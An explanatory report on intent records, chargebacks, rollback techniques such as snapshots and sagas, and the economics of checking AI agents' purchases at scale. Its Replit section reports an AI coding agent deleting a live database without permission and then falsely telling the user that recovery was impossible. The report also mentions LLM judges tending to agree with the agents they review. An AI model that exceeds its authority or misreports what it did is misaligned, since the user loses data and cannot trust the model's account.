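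A cryptographic signature makes any later change to the record detectable. Mastercard and Google have also developed Verifiable Intent, an open standard for such records that works with AP2. Greenwood sees it as a possible shared source of evidence for chargebacks, but only if the companies handling the purchase use it. EMVCo, which manages technical standards for card payments, is working on a way to share information across the card industry about what a consumer authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

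On 13 October 2026 American Express published its own framework, Intent Intelligence. The Paypers' *American Express publishes Intent Intelligence framework* sets out how it works:

1. The software records the customer's instructions and limits, and she confirms her identity and approves them.
2. The system creates an identifier for that record and a token representing its main limits.
3. The agent exchanges the token for a payment credential, which it uses instead of the real card number.
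4. The issuer and others can check later steps, including a dispute, against the record.

The limits can be fairly elaborate. etailment's *American Express* (2026) gives the example of an agent that may buy travel insurance only if it has already booked the flights. Customers can also set an expiry date or tell the agent to wait until a product is back in stock.

The main difference from other systems is that the issuer gets the record before the agent pays. An American Express executive gave the example of a customer who asks for white Nike shoes in size 9, but the agent mistakenly orders from Adidas. The system would block the payment, according to Infobae's *Crean un sistema para frenar compras no autorizadas por humanos* (2026). This is much better than a chargeback because there is no sale to undo and no shop to charge for it.

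Visa instead sets rules for the companies that provide agents. Goodwin reports that a provider must register with the network, verify the user's instruction, enforce limits that match it, and keep records of each transaction. Complying probably protects the provider from network fines, but its users can still sue it for exceeding their instructions.

### What an intent record can prove

A well-made record can show who approved an agent's instructions and when, and that nobody has changed them since. If those instructions set a $150 limit and the agent spent $180, the record shows that the agent exceeded the limit, and the shopper no longer has to persuade anyone that she set it.

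The same record can also defeat her claim. If she signed instructions for "running shoes, best available, up to $200", the shop can use them to show that its $180 pair was what she authorised. Signing vague instructions mainly protects the seller, because they authorise almost anything.

Laurence Booth, who runs the British payments company Trust Payments, told ABC Money that asking for "the best" or "good value" makes intent much more subjective than naming a specific product at a specific price. A better format for the record can't fix this, because the shopper may not know what she means by "best" until she has run in the shoes.

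The record can also be wrong from the start. Suppose the buyer says "the best running shoes for my usual route" and the agent writes down "running shoes, highest rated". She approves it without noticing that the route is missing. Every later check passes because the purchase matches the record. Her signature proves that she approved the wording, but she may not have read it. The experiments with programmers showed that people miss serious problems in approval prompts.

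The intent record doesn't show whether the shop delivered the right shoes or settle what the shop must prove. Greenwood asks whether a merchant should have to show that it fulfilled the order as advertised, or that the consumer had authorised the agent to buy. The shop can easily prove fulfilment from its own files, but to prove authorisation it needs the intent record, which someone else may hold. The lawyers on Mondaq add that the parties must be able to preserve the record, link it to the purchase and produce it in a dispute that may arise months later.

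### American Express's promise to cover agent errors

In April 2026 American Express promised to protect cardholders from charges caused by an AI agent's error. This goes further than Regulation Z, under which the cardholder would probably be liable for them. But the promise is for "the future", and the company has not yet published the full terms.

According to the summary in American Express' *The next generation of commerce*, the company protects a customer against an agent's error only if the agent is registered with the company and has sent it the customer's approved instructions. The purchase must depart from those instructions, and the customer must first try to return it if possible. If she qualifies, the protection covers the full price and other reasonable charges that the error directly caused.

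Claims may fail if the instructions were "subjective or non-verifiable", and the company gives "best" and "really nice" as examples. The shopper who asked for the best running shoes would therefore probably get nothing, and so would the traveller who asked for a "quiet" hotel. But a traveller who asked for free cancellation would have a good claim if the agent booked a nonrefundable room.

The exclusion is understandable, since otherwise anyone could wear the shoes for a week and decide they weren't the best, but it leaves the protection fairly narrow. If an instruction is clear enough to check after the purchase, a program could often have checked it beforehand and blocked the payment. The promise matters most when the issuer had too little information at checkout to make that check.

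A card issuer can see that an order went to Adidas instead of Nike, but a payment request doesn't normally show that the agent chose black Nikes instead of white ones. American Express is developing a service to share what is in the shopping cart, but its technical specifications were still unfinished in April 2026. Until shops send those details, American Express would have to discover such errors afterwards and pay for them.

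American Express told Musat that it would also protect merchants from chargebacks when the agent made the mistake. This seems fairer than charging a shop that filled its order correctly. American Express would bear the loss, at least initially, which gives it a reason to remove careless agents from its register. If criminals took over an agent, the company would treat the purchase as fraud under its existing rules.

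American Express can offer this more easily than a Visa bank because it often acts as issuer, network and acquirer at once, so it can settle both sides of a dispute itself. On Visa's network, the same promise would need agreement between two banks that each want the other to pay.

It is too early to know whether any of this works. In October 2026 Intent Intelligence had no live integrations, according to ABC Money. American Express hadn't seen a rise in disputes linked to agents, though this may be because so few people use agents to pay. Luke Gebb, the executive in charge of the project, told Fortune (2026) in April that there had probably been as many press releases about agent purchases as there had been purchases.

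In late November, the company also warned customers that an AI agent signing in to their account with the customer's credentials might no longer be able to connect, according to Slashdot's *Will AI Bots Ever Catch on for Online Shopping?* (2026). Even if such agents can still connect, customers will need a registered agent to get the promised protection.

### The agent's provider is missing from the dispute

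On 22 September 2026 six banks (ASB, Bank of America, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, ING and NatWest) published principles for purchases by AI agents. They warned that liability is unclear and that disputes processes "do not involve all relevant parties", according to PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026). They also worry that some providers will steer agents towards payment methods with weaker safeguards. The banks have a commercial interest in saying so, since they would lose business if agents stopped using their cards and accounts, but many of those alternatives do lack chargebacks.

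A chargeback moves money between the shopper, the two banks and the shop. The company that provides the agent isn't in that chain, so it pays nothing, even though its software misread "running shoes", it has the best evidence of what went wrong, and only it can fix the software.

Large shops may be able to pass the loss to the provider by contract, as Goodwin points out, but small ones seldom have the bargaining power. A network could instead make registered providers pay when an intent record shows that their agent broke a clear instruction. Chargebacks already give shops a reason to be careful, and this rule would give providers the same reason. It wouldn't help when the user asked for the "best" option, because the record can't show that anyone made a mistake.

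## Software rollback: undoing what an AI agent did

The company that provides an AI agent has no part in a chargeback, but it can build an undo function into the agent's software. Engineers mainly do this with snapshots and sagas. A *snapshot* is a saved copy of a system that they can restore later. A *saga* pairs each step of a job with another step that offsets its effects. Snapshots suit files and databases that one organisation controls. Sagas can also handle actions that involve outside companies, such as airlines and hotels, though some effects often remain.

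### Snapshots

Suppose a small travel agency keeps its bookings in a database and takes a snapshot every midnight. At 3 p.m. its AI agent deletes all the June bookings by mistake. The agency can restore the midnight copy without working out exactly what the agent did, but it loses everything its staff have entered since midnight.

More frequent snapshots reduce that loss, and so does merging the saved copy with later work. Waghmare and Sufi, who found that restoring a file could erase other people's edits, also tested a merge that removes only the agent's change. It worked on all four test files when the later edit was in a different paragraph. When both edits were on the same line, the merge program left the file unchanged for a person to resolve, which is sensible because the program has no way to determine which version people want.

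Restoring a snapshot doesn't change anyone else's records. If the agent bought a flight at 2 p.m. and the agency then restores its midnight snapshot, the airline still has the booking and the money. The agency has deleted its own record of the purchase, so it may buy the flight again.

### A trip booking in which the hotel fails

An ordinary database transaction is all or nothing, and the database often locks the records involved until it finishes. Locking records for a few milliseconds is fine, but a job lasting hours would keep other users who need those records waiting. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting long jobs into short transactions, each with a *compensating transaction* to run if a later step fails.

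Call the steps T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ and let Cᵢ compensate for Tᵢ. The system guarantees either that all n steps finish or, if it stops after step j, that it runs

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

It compensates in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones.

Trip bookings are a common example, as in the software tutorial *fault tolerance and data consistency using distributed sagas*. Suppose the traveller's agent reserves a hire car, buys a £200 flight and asks a hotel for a quiet room, explaining that the traveller has epilepsy. The hotel is full, so the agent cancels the flight and then the car.

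| Step | What the agent does when the hotel is full | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve a car with free cancellation | Cancels it | Nothing, so this is a reversal |
| Buy a £200 flight with a £40 cancellation fee | Cancels it and gets £160 back | A £40 loss, so this is compensation |
| Ask the hotel for a room | Nothing, since there is no booking to cancel | The hotel knows about the epilepsy, and the agent can neither reverse nor compensate for that |

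The step that failed thus did the only permanent harm, and a log that says "hotel: failed, nothing to undo" would miss it.

Other people can also see a half-finished saga, so the airline may turn away another passenger while the agent briefly holds the last seat.

The order of the steps matters too. If the hotel booking fails on one trip in five, buying the flight first costs an average of £8 a trip in cancellation fees. Booking the hotel first avoids these fees, provided the agent can cancel the room for free if the flight then falls through. In general, the agent should start with steps that are likely to fail and cheap to undo.

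Researchers have built sagas for AI agents. According to *POLAR* (2026), a paper on preventing risky actions by agents, the SagaLLM system creates the compensating steps when it plans the job. Another system, STRATUS, keeps a stack of completed actions for a separate undo agent to reverse. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) objects that SagaLLM has a language model choose the compensating action and its inputs, and the model can make up either. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern*, a guide for engineers, warns that compensation depends on the application. Someone who knows the airline's cancellation rules should therefore write the compensating step for a flight booking in advance.

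### When the agent doesn't know whether a step worked

Suppose the hotel's website stops responding just after the agent clicks "book". The hotel may never have received the request, or it may have confirmed the room but its reply was lost. If the agent tries again, the traveller may get two rooms. If it gives up and cancels the flight, the traveller may have a room but no flight.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents respond when an action succeeds but the confirmation never reaches them. The researchers ran 12 tasks, such as renewing a subscription or wiring money, first normally and then with this fault. Two small language models completed 83.5% of the normal runs. When the researchers repeated those successful runs with the fault, the agents recovered in only 46.7%. Agents that simply retried duplicated the action in 53.3% of all their trials.

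The usual remedy is an *idempotency key*, a label that the agent attaches to a request so that a server receiving the request twice acts on it only once. In the three of the 12 tasks whose servers recognised such keys, agents with keys always recovered and never duplicated anything. In five tasks whose servers had no protection against repeats, simple retrying caused a duplicate in all 400 trials.

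The main study used models far smaller than the leading ones, but Sah and colleagues also found a gap between normal performance and recovery in commercial models. A better agent could check whether the booking exists before trying again, but only the hotel can make its server recognise a key.

### Four classes of action

Besides the reversible, compensable and irreversible actions described earlier, *Revisable by Design* has a fourth class, idempotent actions, which need no undoing.

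| Class | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | The action changes nothing in the outside world | Looking up room prices |
| Reversible | Another action restores the earlier state exactly | Adding a trip to a private calendar, then deleting it |
| Compensable | Another action leaves an acceptable state | Cancelling a flight for a fee |
| Irreversible | No compensation exists, or it costs too much | Deleting the only copy of a photograph |

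In symbols, an action *a* is reversible if it has an inverse *a*⁻¹ for which

exec(*a*⁻¹) ∘ exec(*a*) ≡ id

The expression reads from right to left, and *id*, the identity, means no change at all.

The paper's formula for the idempotent class, exec(*a*) ∘ exec(*a*) ≡ exec(*a*), is too broad because it requires only that doing something twice has the same effect as doing it once. "Cancel all my bookings" meets that requirement, even though it changes the state of the world. The paper's written description excludes such actions, so software should follow the description instead.

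The paper's main result is that some costs of undoing are unavoidable. Once an agent has bought a flight that the traveller no longer wants, a better planner can't avoid the cancellation fee. This follows directly from the definitions, but it is useful in practice because it means developers can lower the cost only by changing the agent's tools or workflow, for example by adding a cancellation function or leaving irreversible steps until last.

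*Revisable by Design* also proposes a rule for how far an agent should go back when users change their minds. The agent finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions and returns to the point just before it. In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, this rule produced results about as good as starting again and discarded roughly one-fifteenth as many completed steps.

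However, the rule undoes everything after that point. If the agent booked the hotel before the flight and the traveller then wants a different hotel, the agent would cancel a flight that still fits the trip and pay £40. The paper's proof that this is the cheapest point to return to leaves out the option of keeping later steps that still fit, which a travel agent should consider.

### AgentRewind: going back to before the mistake

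In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built and tested a snapshot system for agents that do long engineering jobs. It saves the agent's conversation and the changes to its working files each time the language model makes a decision. An agent that gets stuck can choose an earlier checkpoint and write a note about what went wrong. The system then restores the conversation and files from that point and adds the note, so the agent can try something else.

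The researchers tested it on 82 tasks, each with five to 12 requirements. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the success rate rose from 62.2% to 87.8%. They also took 50 runs in which an ordinary agent had got stuck and tried each one again from the same state. Agents that could rewind recovered in 30% of these runs, compared with 8% for agents that could only carry on.

In one task, an agent had to repair some astronomy software and leave six deliberately damaged test files unchanged. The ordinary agent repaired the software but then overwrote the files, and its replacements didn't match the originals. An agent that started from scratch after each failure got the files back but lost the repairs, and failed on all 26 restarts. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the point after it had repaired the software but before it overwrote the files, and finished the job.

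Removing parts of the system showed how much each one mattered.

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Without restoring the files | 43.9% |
| Without restoring the conversation | 65.9% |
| Without the note about the failed attempt | 51.2% |

The version that restored the conversation but not the files did worse than the agent that couldn't rewind at all, probably because it then acted on wrong information about its files. The travel agency that restores its database but not the airline's is in a similar position.

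These are strong results, though the researchers built the 82 tasks themselves. The gain was smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of tests, where success rose from 78.7% to 83.1%. Each time the agent submitted its work in the 82 main tasks, a checking program reported the first requirement it had failed, whereas nobody would have told the traveller's assistant that the room had no window. Zhuang and colleagues say that AgentRewind restores only files in the agent's workspace and can't undo network requests or calls to outside services.

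### Replit: the agent said that recovery was impossible

In July 2025 an AI coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database without permission while working for Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr. The agent told him that he couldn't restore the database, but according to IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, Replit had saved checkpoints that made recovery possible. A Replit spokesperson said the agent had "hallucinated" the answer, and that the company had since made it search Replit's documentation.

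The agent's claim was plausible because deleting a database without a backup is usually permanent, but a language model can give a plausible answer about recovery without checking whether a backup exists. A user who believes a false answer may stop looking for a way to recover the data while the deletion can still be undone. In the earlier inequality, this makes *d*, the time it takes to decide what to do, much longer, perhaps endless.

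The opposite mistake could be worse. If a booking agent asks only before making non-refundable bookings, and it misclassifies the basement room as refundable, it will book the room without asking.

One alternative is to record in advance how far people can undo each action. Waghmare and Sufi did this for 536 tools that agents can use. They classed 203 of the tools as changing something, and 115 of those, or 57%, as irreversible. AI helped draft these labels. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them, again with AI suggestions, only 75 of the new ratings matched the list. In most of the other cases, Sufi rated the tool's action as harder to undo than the list did.

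Undo instructions also need testing. Waghmare and Sufi tried the documented way to undo a saved change in Git, a program that tracks versions of code. It normally worked, but during a merge it restored the files and lost the record of the merge.

Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC told IT Brew that companies should give critical jobs to an ordinary script instead of an agent. The script can write an "undo file" that records the original state or the exact steps needed to restore it. A person can then check that file without relying on the agent's account of what it did.

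### Shared rollback infrastructure

Few researchers have built rollback into agents that keep memories and permissions between tasks. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on such agents and found some rollback mechanism in only 27, or about 6%. None tested whether an agent could undo its effects on other systems after its authority had lapsed. This matters because a traveller who discovers the basement booking may immediately cut off the agent's access, leaving it unable to cancel. The survey isn't exhaustive and doesn't measure how many commercial products have an undo button.

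Chan and colleagues propose building rollback as infrastructure outside the agents. It would include a way to undo an action and a standard way to request the reversal. A user could ask a bank to reverse a payment by a malfunctioning agent, or a messaging system's operator could withdraw harmful messages spreading between agents. Two users could also let their agents trade on condition that the deal is reversed if an independent monitor finds that one agent manipulated the other.

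They include leaks of sensitive information among the actions that rollback might undo, which seems too hopeful once someone has read it.

Reviewing the requests would take staff or computing time. Merchants would have less predictable sales, so Chan and colleagues suggest that governments may need to encourage adoption where the benefits justify it. They compare this to the American law that lets cardholders dispute fraudulent charges.

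An example shows why they worry that users would watch their agents less. Suppose one booking in 20 is wrong, each wrong booking costs the traveller £100, and checking a booking takes £2 worth of time. If checking catches every mistake, it saves an average of £5 a booking, so it is worth doing. With free rollback, the traveller loses nothing by not checking, and other people pay for the mistakes.

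A deductible, one of the insurance terms that Chan and colleagues suggest, would address this directly. If the traveller has to pay the first £50 of each mistake, checking saves them an average of £2.50 and is worthwhile again. A flat premium wouldn't help, because the traveller pays it whether or not they check. A premium would help only if it rose for people who often asked for rollbacks or whose agents were unreliable.

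### Where rollback stops

Chan and colleagues point out that rollback can be useful even if few organisations adopt it. This holds inside a company, which can restore its own files and payroll records without asking anyone else. The security company Rubrik already sells a "rewind" function that restores files, databases and settings after an agent changes them. But Devvret Rishi, a manager at Rubrik, told IT Brew that bank transfers and other actions outside a company's control are harder to undo.

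*Agent libOS* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a review of software designed to recover from failures. A system's own log can't guarantee anything about outside effects without a specific mechanism, such as a compensating transaction or a server that recognises repeated requests. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, notes that each outside operation needs an inverse, and that current production systems fall furthest short of the proposed design on rollback. Rollback is harder still when several agents have acted on one another's results.

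A travel agency can restore its own records to the minute before its AI agent booked a hotel room, but the hotel's records will still show a confirmed booking at a non-refundable rate. Only the hotel can cancel it. If the hotel has agreed to a shared rollback system, it must honour the agent's cancellation request. Otherwise the agent can only ask, though a bond might pay for some of the harm. Whether the traveller gets any money back will depend on the contract and the law.

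## What speed and volume do to undo windows

The traveller can spend an afternoon arguing about one basement room, but a service whose AI agents place thousands of orders a day can't do that for every mistake, and its staff won't know which orders contain most of the mistakes. Once there are more orders than people can check, losses grow faster than the number of orders.

### A simple model of the loss

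Suppose the service's agents order supplies for small firms. The average order costs $50, and a wrong one wastes the whole price. Staff check as many orders as they can, picked at random, and try to reverse the mistakes they find. The average loss left each day is

n × e × L × (1 − q × d × r)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| n | Orders a day | 200 or 20,000 |
| e | Share of orders that are wrong | 1% |
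| L | Loss from each wrong order | $50 |
| c | Orders that staff can check a day | 400 |
| q | Share of orders that staff check: c/n, or 1 if they can check them all | 1 or 0.02 |
| d | Chance that a check finds the mistake | 0.8 |
| r | Chance that staff can still reverse it | 0.9 |

(The letters *n* and *d* stood for periods of time in the earlier inequality. Here they have the meanings in the table.)

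The first part, n × e × L, is what the mistakes would cost if nobody checked the orders. The product q × d × r is the chance that staff check a wrong order, spot the mistake and reverse it in time.

| | 200 orders a day | 20,000 orders a day |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong orders | 2 | 200 |
| Loss with no checking | $100 | $10,000 |
| Share of orders checked | 100% | 2% |
| Loss left after checking | $28 | $9,856 |

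When the number of orders rises 100-fold, the loss rises about 350-fold, because there is time to check only 400 orders a day. Each unchecked order adds 50 cents of loss. A check saves an average of 36 cents, so each order up to the 400th adds only 14 cents, and checking can never save more than $144 a day.

Hiring more people to check orders at random would cost more than it saves. At $30 an hour, a person who checks 400 orders in eight hours costs 60 cents per check, while each check saves an average of 36 cents. The checks pay for themselves only if the average mistake costs more than about $83.

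A longer undo window helps when people are slow to notice mistakes, because it raises r. If staff could reverse every mistake they found, the loss at 200 orders a day would fall from $28 to $20. At 20,000 orders a day, it would fall only from $9,856 to $9,840, because staff don't check 98% of the orders, however long the window lasts.

The problem can be even worse if staff check orders in the sequence they arrive. Suppose suppliers accept returns for 14 days and 20,000 orders come in each day. An order placed seven hours after the start has more than 5,700 others ahead of it, and by the time staff reach it, the 14 days have passed. From then on, they check only orders that can no longer be returned. Even if suppliers accepted returns for a year, staff would be too late for orders placed after about the first week. They would do better to abandon the backlog and check recent orders.

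### Getting more from each check

The model assumes that staff pick orders at random and that every mistake costs the same. In practice, staff can choose better. The table shows what several changes would do at 20,000 orders a day, using invented but plausible numbers.

| Change | Loss left each day |
|---|---|
| Staff check 400 random orders | $9,856 |
| Staff check the 400 largest orders | $7,120 |
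| An alarm picks 400 orders that include half the mistakes | $6,400 |
| Spending caps halve the average loss, and staff check 400 random orders | $4,928 |
| An AI reviewer checks every order and finds 80% of mistakes | $2,800 |
| An AI reviewer checks every order and finds 40% of mistakes | $6,400 |

The second row shows the case where a mistake in one of the 400 largest orders costs $1,000 and a mistake in any other costs about $31. The average mistake still costs $50, but checking the large orders saves 20 times as much as checking random ones.

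A spending cap doesn't need a reviewer. Tomašev and colleagues suggest capping each transaction by agents with a poor or short record, and raising the cap as they prove reliable. But a cap blocks some orders that the principal wants. The service also needs a cap on total spending, as Knight Capital's losses showed.

An alarm can flag orders that are several times the usual price or quantity, or that break a limit in the intent record. It would miss the basement room, which had an ordinary price and broke no written limit.

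An AI reviewer can check every order, but its false alarms add up because most orders are fine. Suppose it finds 160 of the 200 wrong orders and wrongly flags 2% of the other 19,800. It would then raise 396 false alarms, so most of the orders it flags would be fine. If it cancelled them all automatically, it would create more mistakes than it fixed. If people had to confirm each cancellation, they would review 556 cases a day, far fewer than 20,000 but still above their limit of 400.

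Like an escrow evaluator, it may share the buying agent's blind spots, as in the last row of the table. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, warn that a language model used as a judge may also tend to agree with the agents it judges. Their report, which the Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's industry department in August 2026, covers AI agents that interact within and between organisations.

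The report also predicts that human reviewers will get worse as they get busier. They come to trust the software too much, tire of repeated requests and eventually lose the skill to judge them. The model's 80% catch rate may therefore be too high. If staff caught mistakes only as often as Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands, about 14% of the time, the loss at 200 orders a day would be $88 instead of $28, even though they checked every order.

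Reid and colleagues propose a maximum workload for each reviewer. If the queue exceeds it, the system must slow down, pause its less important agents or bring in more reviewers. They also suggest slipping known errors into the queue to measure how many the reviewers catch. Both ideas are sensible, and the second would let the service measure d. But a service that slows down to match its reviewers loses some of the speed the agents were meant to provide.

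### Commitments built on a mistake

The model treats each order as separate, but agents often act on the results of their earlier actions. Suppose an agent buys the wrong printer for a firm, then orders toner that fits only that printer, books an installer and signs a service contract. To get back to where it started, the firm has to undo all of these commitments, and each may have a different supplier and deadline.

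Suppose the agent makes one such commitment an hour, and the firm has a 95% chance of reversing each one, independently of the others. The chance of reversing all n commitments is 0.95ⁿ, which is about 60% after ten hours and 29% after a day. The firm could still have 13 days left to return the printer, but it would also have to reverse the commitments the agent has made since.

A human assistant might make the same chain of purchases over several weeks, giving somebody time to see the printer before the later purchases. An AI agent can finish the whole chain before the printer ships, which shortens the useful part of the undo window without changing its official length.

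The supplier's actions also make a commitment harder to reverse. Reid and colleagues point out that the supplier may ship goods, set aside stock or hire subcontractors. As with the hotel booking, the principal then can't undo the commitment alone, and negotiation and courts are both slower than software.

They give the example of a company that authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000 on servers. Partway through several days of negotiation, someone realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and changes it in the company's system. But the agent checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The company ends up in the marketplace's dispute process even though someone noticed the mistake in time. Checking authority again just before committing would have prevented this with almost no effort.

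The problem grows when agents hire other agents. Tomašev and colleagues propose *liability firebreaks*, fixed points in a chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that follows or stop and ask the human principal for renewed authority. In the printer example, a firebreak before the service contract would have given the firm a chance to say that it had the wrong printer. If the agent's operator had accepted liability instead, the firm would at least have known whom to ask for compensation.

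### The same mistake for thousands of principals

Independent mistakes are fairly predictable. With 20,000 orders a day and a 1% error rate, the service would place about 170 to 230 wrong orders on most days. If it split its orders equally among 100 suppliers, each would get around two wrong orders a day and could plan for the returns.

Mistakes by AI agents may not be independent, because many agents run on the same model. Suppose an update makes every agent read "ream" as "box" when it orders paper. In an extreme case, all 20,000 orders are wrong on one day in every hundred and none on the others. The average error rate is still 1%, but on the bad day the service wastes $1 million, and each supplier gets 200 wrong orders instead of two.

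A shared mistake this large is easier to notice. The staff's 400 random checks would normally find about three wrong orders, but about 320 on the bad day. The service could then stop its agents and ask to cancel everything without checking the other orders one by one. So the model, which counts only the orders that staff check, overstates the loss from this kind of mistake.

Reversing many paper orders at once is harder because suppliers may not have enough staff to handle the cancellations, cash for the refunds or room for the returned paper. In Chan and colleagues' account of rollbacks, merchants fear this unpredictability. A supplier that accepts two returns a day might refuse 200, or change its terms so that it no longer has to accept them.

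Using several agent companies reduces this risk only if their agents run on different underlying models. Reid and colleagues note that agents from different organisations are likely to use the same few commercial models, and a firm usually can't see which model the other side's agent runs on. A shared mistake that affects only one order in 50 might also go unnoticed, because to each principal it would look like an occasional slip.

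Agents can cause trouble together even when each makes a reasonable choice. Reid and colleagues describe an energy market in which one supplier cuts its price slightly and thousands of shopping agents switch to it at once. The supplier raises its price to cope with the demand, so the agents move to the next cheapest, which then raises its price too. If customers have a cooling-off right, the supplier that the agents abandon in each round could face thousands of cancelled contracts.

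One proposed remedy is a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and the resulting transaction. Another is a *circuit breaker*, which pauses or slows trading when too many agents make the same move. Someone has to watch the whole market to know when to trigger it, because each customer sees only one ordinary switch. Stock exchanges already do this for share trading, but an energy market might have nobody to do it.

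### The cost of keeping windows open

An undo window also costs money even when nobody uses it. The service's 20,000 daily orders at $50 each come to $1 million a day. If every payment stays in escrow for 14 days, suppliers are always waiting for $14 million. At an interest rate of 8% a year, the delay costs them about $3,070 a day, or 15 cents an order, and they will probably add it to their prices.

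The 400 random checks save only $144 a day, and keeping the window open would cost the service about 21 times as much. That cost grows with volume whether or not anyone has time to use the window. An AI reviewer that checked every order and found 80% of the mistakes would save $7,200 a day, more than the window costs.

Faster checking allows a shorter window. If the AI reviewer finished within a day, a one-day hold would tie up $1 million and cost about $220 a day. But a one-day hold works only for mistakes visible in the order itself. If a chair takes a week to arrive, the buyer can't find out within a day that it is uncomfortable.

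A cooling-off right ties up less money than escrow because the supplier usually has the payment while the window is open and needs to keep only enough cash for the refunds it expects. But the buyer doesn't have escrow's protection if the supplier goes bankrupt, and the supplier still has to pay for handling returns.

Someone has to decide which purchases are worth the expense. Tomašev and colleagues suggest cheap delegation for routine jobs and more heavily checked delegation for critical ones. They worry that poorer users could then be left to rely on unchecked agents, so they want a minimum level of reliability for everyone. They also want rules requiring certain checks, such as those on financial transactions, because agents competing on price and speed have a reason to skip them.

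### How often buying agents get it wrong

The 1% error rate in the model is only an illustration. The loss is proportional to it, so a 5% rate would mean a loss of $49,280 a day at 20,000 orders. Experiments with buying agents show several kinds of mistake, but they don't provide a reliable error rate for ordinary purchases.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested agents in a simulated market built at Microsoft. In one version, agents for 100 customers bought Mexican food from 300 restaurants, each with its own AI agent. A customer might want a particular dish, outdoor seating and live music. A purchase that lacked any of these was worth nothing to the customer, who still paid the full price. The researchers added up all the customers' gains and losses.

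Some models came very close to the best possible result when the researchers gave the agents the three best matches for each request. But when the agents had to search for themselves, customers' total gain fell as the number of search results rose from three to 100.

| Model | Fall in customers' total gain |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.3% |
| GPT-5, with minimal reasoning | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65.4% |

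Customers also lose out when an agent buys the right meal at too high a price, so these figures aren't error rates. The customers and restaurants were invented, and developers have since released much stronger models, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a current agent would do in a real shop.

The experiment does show how different agents can make the same mistake. All the models tended to accept the first offer they received, which made a quick reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a restaurant as a better offer. Most also contacted only a few of the restaurants they found. A seller that learned this could win orders from many agents by answering first. Each customer would get an acceptable meal and might never learn that a better one was available, so a right to cancel would rarely help.

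In a small trial in 2025, a Claude model ran a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month and lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than they cost, told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist, and passed up an offer of $100 for drinks it could have bought for $15. An undo window might have helped with the cube sales, but not with the drinks, because the agent never made that sale.

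In a later experiment, Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 Anthropic employees and agreed 186 deals worth a little over $4,000. People whose agents used a weaker model got worse deals but didn't seem to notice. The sample was a small group of volunteers from one company, and people may not want to reverse a deal because they paid a few dollars too much. But if people can't tell that their agent did badly, they won't use any device that requires them to complain.

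It is also hard to say how much agents buy today. Xiong and colleagues found that most of the agents listed in the public registries they studied were placeholders. Only 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file with at least one working service address. That suggests roughly 12,000 usable agents across the three blockchains, and some of those may have no customers.

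Ownership was also concentrated, with the top 1% of wallets owning 58.5% of the agents registered on Ethereum and 54.9% of those on Base. If one owner's agents run the same software, a fault could affect them all, so thousands of listed agents may represent far fewer independent decisions.

Few shopping services are likely to have agents placing 20,000 orders a day yet, so most could still check a large share of purchases, at least the expensive ones. That is a good reason to measure error rates now, while people can still find out which purchases were wrong.

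### Proposals for faster dispute systems

Reid and colleagues recommend that organisations agree on cancellation periods for high-value commitments, and on who will settle disputes and what evidence will count. They caution that such arrangements can undo a bad agreement "only at human speed". This caution is not an experimental result, but the backlog in the model shows why it matters, since an agent can make another 10,000 purchases while two managers discuss the first.

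The report's other proposals are meant to catch mistakes earlier. Before committing, each agent would send the other a structured statement of the terms, which software could compare for differences. A purchase above a set value would need a person's approval. Other deals could go through a *clearance period*, when a principal can intervene before the transaction becomes final.

Comparing the two sides' terms, as matching does in share trading, would catch a disagreement over whether "delivery" means dispatch or arrival, but not an order for the wrong printer if both sides' terms agree. A clearance period also needs a rule for what happens when nobody responds. If the deal goes through unless someone objects, a service that can check only 400 of its 20,000 daily orders will let the other 19,600 through unseen. If the deal is cancelled unless someone approves it, the service will lose most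 of its good orders.

These proposals also need organisations that have agreed on common rules. When agents deal with strangers on the open internet, Reid and colleagues find that no single operator can stop a failure from spreading from one platform to another. Nobody has set up a way to coordinate rollbacks across platforms, and it is unclear whether an operator that halted everyone's transactions would be liable for the interruption.

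Tomašev and colleagues propose a payment system that puts more of the burden on the agent doing the work. The customer's payment goes into escrow, and the agent adds a deposit. The job counts as successful unless the customer objects within a fixed period and puts up a matching deposit. If software can't settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides who gets the money. If someone discovers an error after the deadline, the agent keeps its deposit but its reputation score falls.

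The deposit can discourage cheating even when customers check few jobs, but it has to be large. Suppose customers check 2% of jobs and find 80% of the bad work in them, so a cheating agent is caught 1.6% of the time. If the agent gains $50 each time it gets away with cheating, the deposit must exceed about $3,075 to make cheating unprofitable. An operator would need $61.5 million to put up that much for each of 20,000 jobs. A single deposit covering many jobs would be cheaper, but it could run out if all the jobs failed at once.

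A deposit also can't deter a mistake the agent doesn't detect. It gives the agent's operator a useful reason to test the software, but it wouldn't stop the agent from misreading "quiet".

For that reason, another of their proposals may matter more. They would have agents keep dividing a job until someone or something can check each part. "Book a room with free cancellation" needs no further division, because a program can check it. "Book a quiet room" might become "book a room that faces the courtyard and has a window". This makes many mistakes visible before anyone pays, though the traveller still has to agree that those features make a room quiet.

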